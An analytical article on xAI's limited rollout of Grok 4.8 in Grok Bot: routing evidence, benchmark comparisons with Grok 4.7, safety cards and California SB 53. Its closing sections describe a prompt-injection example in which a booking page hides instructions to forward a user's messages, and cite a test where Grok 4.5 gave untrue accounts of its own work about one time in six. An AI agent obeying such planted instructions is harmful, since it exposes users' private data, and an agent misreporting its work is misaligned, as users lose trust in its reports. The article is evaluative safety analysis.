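The evidence is *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a thread on Cursor's user forum from about 1 September. A subscriber noticed many requests to claude-opus-5-thinking-low and cursor-grok-4.6-high-fast, neither of which they had selected in Cursor. The account's credits stopped draining whenever the Bot stopped. Another subscriber counted 52 million tokens of Claude Opus after using 38% of the week's allowance. A Cursor employee replied that Grok Bot picks these models "server-side". The employee later withdrew part of an explanation of the billing, but not this statement.

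The names in those logs appear to include settings as well as models. "Thinking-low" presumably means that the model reasons little before it answers, and "fast" presumably means that it runs in a quicker mode. A company can change such settings without changing the model, so a Bot that suddenly replies faster or checks its work less may still be running the same one.

Speed alone is not enough to identify the fast variant of Grok 4.8, because Grok Bot already had a fast version of Grok 4.6 a month before Musk mentioned the 4.8 variant.

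The evidence for November is much weaker. In *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, an undated forum thread, a user identified the models involved as Grok 4.5 High Fast and Grok 4.6 High Fast. The user had version 1.3.2 of Grok Bot, which suggests a date around the end of November, since version 1.3.0 was new in the week of 23 November. However, a reply quotes an email sent that day telling Cursor Pro subscribers that their plan now included Grok Bot, which happened in late August. The thread is evidence about November only if the later date is right, in which case Grok Bot was still using two models from the summer while xAI tested Grok 4.8.

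There is good evidence that Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 were used in early September. The evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 and the fast Grok 4.8 were used comes from Musk's statements, and no known usage log from November lists either model.

Reports about coding tasks are also hard to trace to Grok 4.8, because Grok Bot can start separate coding agents that run in the user's own Cursor account. According to a reply in *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, these agents use the default model from the user's settings unless the Bot names another. A user who praises Grok Bot for fixing a bug may therefore be describing the work of the model they had set as their default.

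Routing also affects which tasks people would associate with Grok 4.8. According to Schock, when someone asked Musk how it compared with Claude Opus 5.5, he answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. If Grok Bot does pick the best model for each task, the long, difficult jobs that people like to write about would tend to go to Claude. Grok 4.8 would get more of the reminders and calendar checks, which few people write about.

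### Other changes in early November

On 8 November, two days before the Grok 4.8 statement, Musk announced fixes to Grok Bot for token efficiency and "smarter behavior". A subscriber had complained that a $200 plan was running out within hours.

Others had made similar complaints. In *Grok Bot Ultra users*, a Cursor customer who had upgraded to the $200 plan reported using 65% of the weekly allowance on the first day. The customer then cut back, but total usage still reached 84% on the second day and 99% on the third.

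xAI could make Grok Bot use fewer tokens in several ways. The harness could send less stored text with each request, or ask the model to reason for less time. Neither needs a new model. xAI could also reduce the cost of simple requests by sending them to a cheaper model, and the fast variant of Grok 4.8 would be an obvious candidate. No known report explains which of these Musk meant, so the fixes and the new model may even have been partly the same thing.

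Either Grok 4.8 or the fixes of 8 November could produce the improvements that a hopeful user would look for. If, for example, someone's Bot booked a table on 13 November with fewer mistakes and used half as much of the allowance as a week before, the user could not tell which change was responsible.

Grok Bot 1.0 is a third possible cause, though its timing is less clear than TMTPost's date of 12 November suggests. The company's announcement, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), is dated 2 November. Besides the improvements TMTPost listed, it mentions faster browsing and better work on documents and presentations. If the company's date is right, users had already had these improvements for more than a week when Musk promised Grok 4.8. Version 1.0 would then be a poor explanation for a change that began suddenly on, say, 13 November, but a good one for a difference between October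 and mid-November.

### How much does "it feels different" prove?

A small test produces few true sightings and many false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of Grok Bot requests reach Grok 4.8, and that users say "it feels different" after 30% of those requests and 10% of the others.

Out of 1,000 requests, 30 go to Grok 4.8 and lead to 9 such remarks. The other 970 lead to 97. Only 9 of the 106 remarks concern Grok 4.8, so the probability that any one of them does is about 8%. This is Bayes' rule:

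P(Grok 4.8 | remark) = (0.03 × 0.30) / (0.03 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.10) ≈ 0.08.

Users are three times as likely to make the remark with Grok 4.8 as without it, yet more than nine in ten of the remarks are not about Grok 4.8. Musk's announcement could make the remark even weaker evidence. If the announcement led people to notice differences more readily, and raised both rates by ten percentage points, the probability that a given remark is about Grok 4.8 would fall to about 6%.

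The result depends heavily on the share of requests that reach Grok 4.8. The table shows the same calculation for larger shares, and for a more distinctive remark that users make after 30% of Grok 4.8 requests but only 1% of others. Such a remark might be about a new phrase or layout that other models rarely produce.

| Share of requests reaching Grok 4.8 | "It feels different" | A more distinctive remark |
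|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 48% |
| 25% | 50% | 91% |
| 60% | 82% | 98% |

The last row shows why the wording of Musk's October remark matters. If the fast variant was already answering most simple requests, it could have been handling more than half of all requests, and a typical November comment about Grok Bot would probably have been about some version of Grok 4.8. If Musk was describing a plan, and the November test reached only a few accounts, almost none of the comments were about Grok 4.8. Nobody outside xAI is known to have the figure that would settle which is true.

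The calculation also assumes that one model handles each request from start to finish. An agent may call a model dozens of times for one job, and different models may handle different steps. If a booking took 30 calls and each had an independent 3% chance of going to Grok 4.8, about 60% of bookings would involve it at least once, but it would handle an average of only about one call per booking. A user who correctly said that Grok 4.8 had worked on a booking could therefore still be wrong to credit it with the result.

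Asking the Bot for its name does little to identify the model behind it. A language model gives the name that its training and the harness's instructions make most likely, because it can't read a version number from its own weights. If the harness introduces every back-end model as Grok Bot, Claude may well answer that it is Grok. An unfinished Grok 4.8 could call itself Grok 4.7 if its fine-tuning examples included that name. Asking "Are you Grok 4.8?" also suggests an answer, and models often agree with suggestions. Suppose Grok 4.8 says yes 60% of the time and the other models say yes 5% of the time. If Grok 4.8 handles 3% of requests, a yes would be right only about 27% of the time.

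### What would settle it?

The simplest solution would be for Grok Bot to show the exact model and variant beside each step, so that users could report which one they had. A notice that a user had joined the Grok 4.8 test would be less useful, because routing could still send most of that user's requests elsewhere.

Usage logs are the next best evidence, and Cursor's logs have already listed models that Grok Bot's own screen did not show. A user could run a single task with everything else in Cursor switched off, then match the times of the log entries to the Bot's steps. An entry naming Grok 4.8 would be strong evidence that the Bot used it, but a missing entry would be weaker evidence that it did not, since xAI could log an unfinished model under an internal name. The billing meter alone would not be enough, because Cursor counts extra paid usage of Grok Bot and other products together.

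People could misjudge the models' quality even with a perfect log. In another invented example, Grok 4.8 completes 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while Claude completes 98% and 75%. Claude is better at both, but if Grok Bot sends Grok 4.8 only the easy tasks and Claude only the hard ones, the logged success rates will be 95% for Grok 4.8 and 75% for Claude.

To avoid this, someone would have to run the same tasks on Grok 4.8 and the model it replaced, with the same harness version and settings, and without telling the judges which was which. Users can't do this while Grok Bot chooses the model. xAI can, and Tom's Guide reported that it ran blind tests of Grok 4.1 in which users judged the answers.

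Such a test would also need more tasks than one enthusiast is likely to try. xAI would need roughly 290 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 70% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. With 67 tasks per model, the number of jobs VelvetShark had, it could reliably detect only a larger rise, from 70% to about 90%.

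## How does Grok 4.8 compare with Grok 4.7?

xAI has sold Grok 4.7 since 21 September 2026, and several companies have tested it. The published results give a fairly precise measure of how good it is. No leaderboard entry, outside test or company benchmark result is known for Grok 4.8, so outsiders can't tell how much its performance differs from Grok 4.7's.

### Grok 4.7 at its release

xAI kept the token prices of Grok 4.6, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. All rates double when a request contains more than 200,000 tokens of input, according to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026). The context window stayed at 500,000 tokens. The model accepts text and images but produces only text, and customers choose how much it reasons before answering by setting its effort to low, medium, high (the default) or xhigh.

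For the launch, SpaceXAI published scores on seven tests for Grok 4.7, Grok 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Finish long coding tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Carry out software engineering tasks | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
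| EEBench | Solve electrical engineering problems | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for business projects that span several weeks | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete jobs at a command line, where automated tests check the result | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Carry out legal work that involves many steps | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
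| HealthBench Professional | Reply to clinical conversations, for marks against a checklist | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

The AA-Briefcase figures are Elo ratings, as in chess. A model's rating rises when its work beats another model's in a direct comparison. AI judges decide most of these comparisons.

Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on every test. It had the best score of the four models in electrical engineering and law, though it failed about four in five legal tasks. It improved most on the command-line test but scored 20 points below Fable 5.1. It also trailed both rivals on the clinical test.

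xAI reported a further gain on GDPval, which uses tasks from professions such as law, nursing and financial analysis. Grok 4.7 had an Elo rating of 1,695 and Grok 4.6 had 1,605. On the usual scale, a 90-point lead means that judges would prefer the newer model's work about 63% of the time. That is a real improvement, but someone who compared the two on a single document could easily prefer the older model's version.

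xAI mostly ran Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort and Grok 4.6 at high, so the gains over Grok 4.6 are not quite like for like. The exception is DeepSWE, where both ran at high effort and the gain was about six points. The testing company Artificial Analysis later ran Grok 4.6 at xhigh. Its *Grok 4.6* lists scores of 1,538 on AA-Briefcase and 17.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, both slightly below xAI's own figures for high effort. More reasoning apparently did little for Grok 4.6 on those tests, so most of the gain there probably came from improvements in Grok 4.7.

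CursorBench deserves less weight. Owen (2026) noted in *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line* that Cursor had run an earlier version of the test on a model trained on data from Cursor's own users. Cursor also belongs to the same group as xAI; Axios described the acquisition as complete in July.

### What outsiders and Musk found weak

Grok 4.7 did less well in independent tests. On 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* scored it at 54.95% on an index of work such as finance and software, placing it sixth. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 68.90%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.04% and GPT-6 Astra with 63.13%. On GDPval, however, xAI's chart put GPT-6 Astra well below Grok 4.7.

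Grok 4.7 seems more cautious on factual questions than Grok 4.6, but no more knowledgeable. Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, relays results from AA-Omniscience, a test on which a model can decline to answer. Grok 4.7 answered 47% of the questions correctly, against 48% for Grok 4.6. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, was 29%, against 34% for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 therefore gave wrong answers to about 15% of all questions (0.29 × 0.53), and Grok 4.6 to about 18%.

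Grok 4.7 was much larger than Grok 4.6 but did not answer more of the questions correctly. The increase in size from Grok 4.7 to Grok 4.8 is smaller, so it may not noticeably improve accuracy on such questions either.

The reviewers' main complaint was cost. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort wrote about 81,000 output tokens per task, compared with 36,000 for Grok 4.6 at high and 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum. Digital Matters put the resulting cost per task at $3.74 for Grok 4.7 and $1.86 for Grok 4.6. With both models at the default setting, Grok 4.7 still cost 47% more, an increase that the token prices alone did not show.

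According to IT之家, Musk said on 14 September, a week before the release, that Grok 4.7 was roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 but not with the newer Opus 5.1. He also said xAI still had to fix another weakness, the model's multimodal performance, which is how well it handles images and other material besides text. This could matter a good deal in Grok Bot, because an agent that uses websites may have to find buttons and menus in a picture of the screen. It is not known how much xAI fixed before the release, or whether Grok 4.8 is any better with images.

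### What could "major departure" mean?

The phrase could describe how xAI built the model, how capable it is, how it approaches a task, or what it is like to use in Grok Bot. One of these can change without the others. For example, xAI could rebuild a model from scratch and end up with nearly the same answers.

| Possible meaning | What would settle it | Evidence by 6 December | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
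| Different construction | A technical report from xAI | Musk's statements about size, data and software | Probably true |
| Higher capability | Scores for both models on the same test, at the same effort | Musk said scores were rising but gave no values | Unknown |
| Different conduct on the same task | A blind comparison of what both models write and do | None | Plausible but untested |
| Different experience in Grok Bot | Users' accounts, with logs that name the model | Reports of a beta test, but no first-hand account | Unknown |

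The strongest case for a difference between the two models is that they were built differently, although this depends on Musk's word. If the parameter counts are right, xAI did more than train Grok 4.7 for longer. It could still have enlarged Grok 4.7 and kept most of what that model had learned, and a technical report that described this would weaken the case. Grok 4.7 also had a new and larger base model, so it differed from Grok 4.6 in the same way. Grok 4.7's launch scores give a rough idea of what such a change can bring, with large gains on some tests and small ones on others.

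If xAI released Grok 4.8, any gain in capability would be easy to show, but comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark could be badly misleading. Owen explains that Grok 4.6 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 26% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 because the two versions contain different tasks. Scores also changed on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 in August, just behind Anthropic's best models, but the same model scores 31 on the current version of the index. If Grok 4.8 scored 45 on the current version, it would be 14 points ahead of Grok 4.6, despite scoring lower than Grok 4.6 did in August.

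The effort setting can matter just as much. When Artificial Analysis introduced the current index on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum, which cost ten times as much. So xAI could make Grok 4.8 look like a big advance by comparing it at xhigh with Grok 4.7 at low.

A small difference in score between Grok 4.8 and Grok 4.7 would be weak evidence that one is better. Artificial Analysis runs a version of Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 66 tasks, so each task is worth about 1.5 points, and a three-point gain for Grok 4.8 would amount to two more tasks. Grok 4.7's gain over Grok 4.6 amounts to about 12 more tasks, which is hard to attribute to luck.

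Comparing how the models behave requires other measures, because two models can get the same score in very different ways. AutomationBench-AA, which is closer than most tests to the work Grok Bot does, has 657 tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives to achieve and guardrails, which are things the model must not disturb. A model scores zero on a task if it breaks a guardrail. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it completed.

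Two models can both score 70% and behave differently. One might complete 70% of the objectives in every task and never break a guardrail, while the other completes every objective but breaks a guardrail in 30% of tasks, perhaps by emailing a customer it should have left alone. That difference would matter to most people deciding which model to give access to their email.

Artificial Analysis also scores models on style, including warmth, organization and the use of filler. Grok 4.6 got 25 for warmth and 92 for conviction. Large differences between Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8 on the same test would support the claim that the two models behave differently, even if their coding and science scores were identical. Similar scores would be evidence against a new personality but would not show whether Grok 4.8 checks its work more often.

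The experience in Grok Bot is the hardest to compare, partly because Grok 4.7 may not be the model that Grok 4.8 replaced there. The usage logs from early September listed Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. A user whose requests moved from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.8 would notice the changes from two releases and might attribute them all to Grok 4.8. Someone who moved from Claude to Grok 4.8 would be comparing two companies' models. Token use could also affect the experience more than quality does. If Grok 4.8 writes as much as Grok 4.7 does at xhigh, it could use up a weekly allowance sooner, even if its work is better.

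### How Musk ranked it against rivals

In September Musk said that Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement, Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable models, and Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. When someone asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to artificial general intelligence, he answered that Grok 5 would be that.

Musk's tone was humbler in November, but his ranking of Grok against its rivals had hardly changed. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) dates his remark about Claude Opus 5.5 to 10 November, the same day as the "major departure" statement. He added that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months. The November remark is weak evidence that the training of Grok 4.8 had gone wrong, because he had already suggested in September that xAI would need Grok 4.9 to reach the leading group.

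IBTimes UK took him to mean that Grok 4.8 would fall short once finished, but he may have meant only the unfinished version he had seen. Either way, he was conceding something to a competitor, which makes the remark more believable than ordinary praise of his own product, though it does not indicate the size of the gap.

It also doesn't conflict with the claim of a major departure. Grok 4.7 nearly doubled Grok 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was still 20 points short of Fable 5.1. By late October, the best score Artificial Analysis had measured on that test was 67%, by the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Grok 4.8 could gain another 18 points and still be well below that score.

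Claude Opus 5.5 led the current Intelligence Index in October with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. If Grok 4.8 scored 20 points more than Grok 4.6, it would reach 51, a very large improvement in four months but still seven points below Opus 5.5.

### Why are there no scores?

Artificial Analysis cannot test Grok 4.8 in its usual way, by sending questions through the developer's API at a chosen effort level, because Grok 4.8 has no public model ID. On 6 December, the company's page for Grok 4.6 still recommended Grok 4.7 as the newer model.

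xAI has the scores, since Musk said they were rising, and it has decent reasons to keep them private for now. A result from 10 November could soon be out of date. With several variants in testing, xAI would also have to say which one had earned the number. And a poor early score might follow the model around long after xAI had fixed the problem.

Musk described the unfinished model in public without giving numbers, so nobody outside xAI can check what he said. Even one dated score, next to Grok 4.7's score on the same test, would have given readers some idea of what "major departure" meant. They would still have had to trust xAI's measurement, as they did with most of the launch results for Grok 4.7.

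The missing scores are weak evidence about Grok 4.8's quality, because models in training usually lack public results whether they are good or bad. Missing scores would be much more suspicious after general release, because xAI could easily publish a comparison with Grok 4.7. In September it published Grok 4.6's results beside Grok 4.7's on all seven tests.

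## What safety information did the limited release require, and what was published?

As of 6 December 2026, no model card, risk assessment or other safety document is known for Grok 4.8. A model card is a developer's report on what a model can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. xAI published full model cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. For Grok 4.7, only a short safety section in the launch announcement is known.

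California law may have required xAI to publish a report before any Bot user got Grok 4.8. That depends on how much computation went into the model and on xAI's main purpose in giving users access, and xAI has disclosed neither.

### Safety results for Grok 4.5 to 4.7

According to xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models. The cards have not always appeared on launch day. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after Axios covered the launch but two days before the date on the company's news page. The first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the model was released. Five days later, xAI corrected several of the card's results, including those on hacking and honesty.

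The table shows some of the safety results from the two cards. Lower is better on every line. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

| Test | What the percentage measures | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks | Attacks that obtain forbidden help | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT | Attacks from a public test set that obtain forbidden help | 1.5% | 3.9% |
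| HackerBench v0.2 | Risky or harmful hacking requests that the model carries out | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| General refusals | Harmful requests in six languages that the model fulfills | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Self-harm | Conversations in which the model fails to decline or to direct the user to help | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| MASK-Rectified | Answers in which the model lies under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |

Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 on three of these tests and worse on the other three. Most of the differences are small, but they are a reason not to assume that Grok 4.8 is at least as safe as Grok 4.7 just because it is newer.

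For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI announced an "entirely new safeguard stack" and said that the model let through 3.3% of risky prompts on HackerBench v0.3, xAI's own benchmark. The reported rate for Grok 4.6 was about twice as high, but xAI measured it on a different version of the test.

A refusal benchmark from the company LatchBio provides an outside check. It mixes routine biology tasks with 46 that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, for example in a mislabeled file. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, for a combined score of 62.1%. No other model tested got above 50% on both. Grok 4.7 scored 62.4%, apparently on the same measure, so the new safeguards made almost no difference to the score.

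Safety results also go out of date when a developer changes a model without renaming it. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 safeguards* found that the version xAI was then serving did significantly better than versions LatchBio had tested earlier, although all were called Grok 4.6. The problem would be worse with Grok 4.8, because xAI was reportedly testing several variants while training continued. A card written in the first week could have described a version that was no longer in use by the third week.

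### What xAI's own framework requires

The current version of xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework took effect on 30 June and covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation (xAI, 2026). xAI calls its evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use" and says they come before "wider deployment".

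The framework has no separate rule for beta tests. A few hundred Bot accounts might not count as public use, and a soft rollout comes before wider deployment almost by definition. But xAI also commits to continue developing a model, or to let anyone use it, only if it judges the risks acceptable. Under that wording, xAI should have made some judgment about Grok 4.8 before giving any outside user access. It promises to document its assessments but not to publish them.

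xAI does mention limited access, as a way to reduce risk. It may offer a model's full functions only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. Grok 4.7 is an example, since xAI gave selected security companies invitation-only access to its hacking abilities. The soft rollout of Grok 4.8 limited the number of users, but no known report suggests that xAI chose them because they were trustworthy.

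Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Grok 4.8 met the safety thresholds in xAI's framework, because the framework gives no numbers for them. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI put that model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry below these thresholds. An earlier version of the framework set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50%. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, xAI announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9% the week after publishing that version. xAI defended this partly by saying that few people would use the model as a general assistant, an argument that would be hard to make for a model in Grok Bot.

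### Test or deployment?

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new "frontier model" or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law defines frontier models as broadly trained, general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

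The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These developers almost certainly include xAI, because SpaceX owns it. A model card can serve as the report.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, says developers must post a report before third parties get a new frontier model. The statute's definition of "deploy", as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, covers giving an outside party a frontier model to use, change, copy or build into other software, but excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".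 This exclusion makes the duty narrower than the summary's wording, which alone would cover almost any test with outside users.

There is a good case that the soft rollout falls under this exception. Grok 4.8 was still in reinforcement learning, Musk expected more polishing, and xAI was reportedly trying several variants. Real tasks from Bot users would help the company choose between the variants and find faults. The exception does not require testers to be unpaid, few or aware of the test. If it applies, xAI would not have to produce a report until a later deployment, such as general release.

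The opposing argument is that the users were customers of a paid product who wanted restaurant reservations and finished spreadsheets. If xAI sent their requests to Grok 4.8 mainly because it was cheaper or faster, evaluation was a side benefit. Almost every company studies how customers use a new model, so if that were enough to qualify, the exception would cover almost every release.

The exception can also be read too narrowly. A realistic test of an agent requires people to give it real work, so if useful work always made a test count as a deployment, developers could hardly test agents with outsiders.

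The argument therefore depends on xAI's primary purpose, and the details of the rollout would be the best evidence of it. If xAI sent 3% of requests to Grok 4.8 for two weeks, compared the results with those of the old model and then ended the test, the release would look like an evaluation. It would look much more like a deployment if a fast variant answered most simple requests for months. Musk's ambiguous October remark about such a variant could mean that Grok Bot was already using one.

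### Why outsiders can't check the 10²⁶ threshold

None of this matters under SB 53 if Grok 4.8 is below the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token. Using a weight takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust it takes about four more, for a total of about six.

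Grok 4.6 is almost certainly a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI says an early version spent five hours speeding up the software that ran it, including the mixture-of-experts code. Grok 4.8 probably has the same design, so Musk's figure of 2.5 trillion total parameters can't be used directly in the formula.

The number of training tokens is also unknown. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest option on the form, so the true number could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. No such summary is known for Grok 4.8.

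All the figures in this table are hypothetical.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 60 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 250 billion | 60 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 400 billion | 60 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 2.5 trillion (every weight) | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

If trained on 60 trillion tokens, the model would cross the threshold at about 280 billion active parameters, or 11% of the total Musk gave. A mixture of experts could plausibly have an active share of 5%, which would put the model well below the threshold, or 15%, which would put it well above.

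Reinforcement learning could also take a model over the frontier-model threshold late in its training. The model in the second row is at 9.0 × 10²⁵ after pretraining. If it then learned from 10 trillion tokens of its own attempts, that would add 1.5 × 10²⁵ by the same formula, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶. It would therefore become a frontier model during reinforcement learning, the stage Grok 4.8 was in when Musk announced the rollout.

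xAI can do this calculation with real numbers. In an earlier version of its framework, xAI (2025) stated that the document complied with SB 53, which suggests that the company expected the law to apply to it. That doesn't show which of its models are above the threshold.

### Why testing matters more for an agent

Grok Bot works in accounts where the user is already signed in. It can send an email or pay a deposit before anyone has read its reasoning, whereas a user can ignore bad advice from a chatbot.

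The Bot also reads text written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a website or email in the hope that the agent will follow them. For example, a restaurant's booking page might contain invisible instructions to forward the user's latest messages to another address. The user has asked for nothing harmful, so a model that is very good at refusing harmful requests from users could still follow the hidden instructions.

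xAI has published a result for this kind of attack before. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, gives a success rate of 0.33 for prompt injection on the agent test AgentDojo, or about one attack in three. The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 list no prompt-injection test, and the Grok 4.7 announcement gives no result for one. xAI may still run such tests privately, since its framework includes a commitment to keep evaluating resistance to these attacks.

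An agent also has to report truthfully on its own work. The Grok 4.5 card includes a test that compares an agent's account of what it did with the state of the files. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, against 59% for Claude Opus 4.8, but a user who relied on Grok 4.5's reports would still have been misled about one time in six. The Grok 4.6 card has no result for this test.

Testing the model alone would miss faults in the harness, the software around the model. The programmer Simon Willison described how Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, could upload the entire directory in which a user started it. One user said the upload had included a password database and private documents. xAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete the data. xAI ran many of the tests in its model cards with Grok Build, but testing whether a model refuses requests would not necessarily detect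 file leaks in the harness.

A report under SB 53 might not cover most of these problems either. It has to summarize assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. An agent that forwards one person's tax return to a thief falls far below that threshold.

A limited release reduces the total harm. Suppose that Grok 4.8 obeyed a third of hidden instructions, that one page in 10,000 contained them, and that each user's Bot read 100 pages a day. There would be about one successful attack a day with 300 users and about 1,000 a day with 300,000 users. In both cases, each user would face about one successful attack every 300 days. Users who knew that the model was unfinished could disconnect their email or bank for a few weeks, but there is no known report that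 xAI told them it was unfinished.
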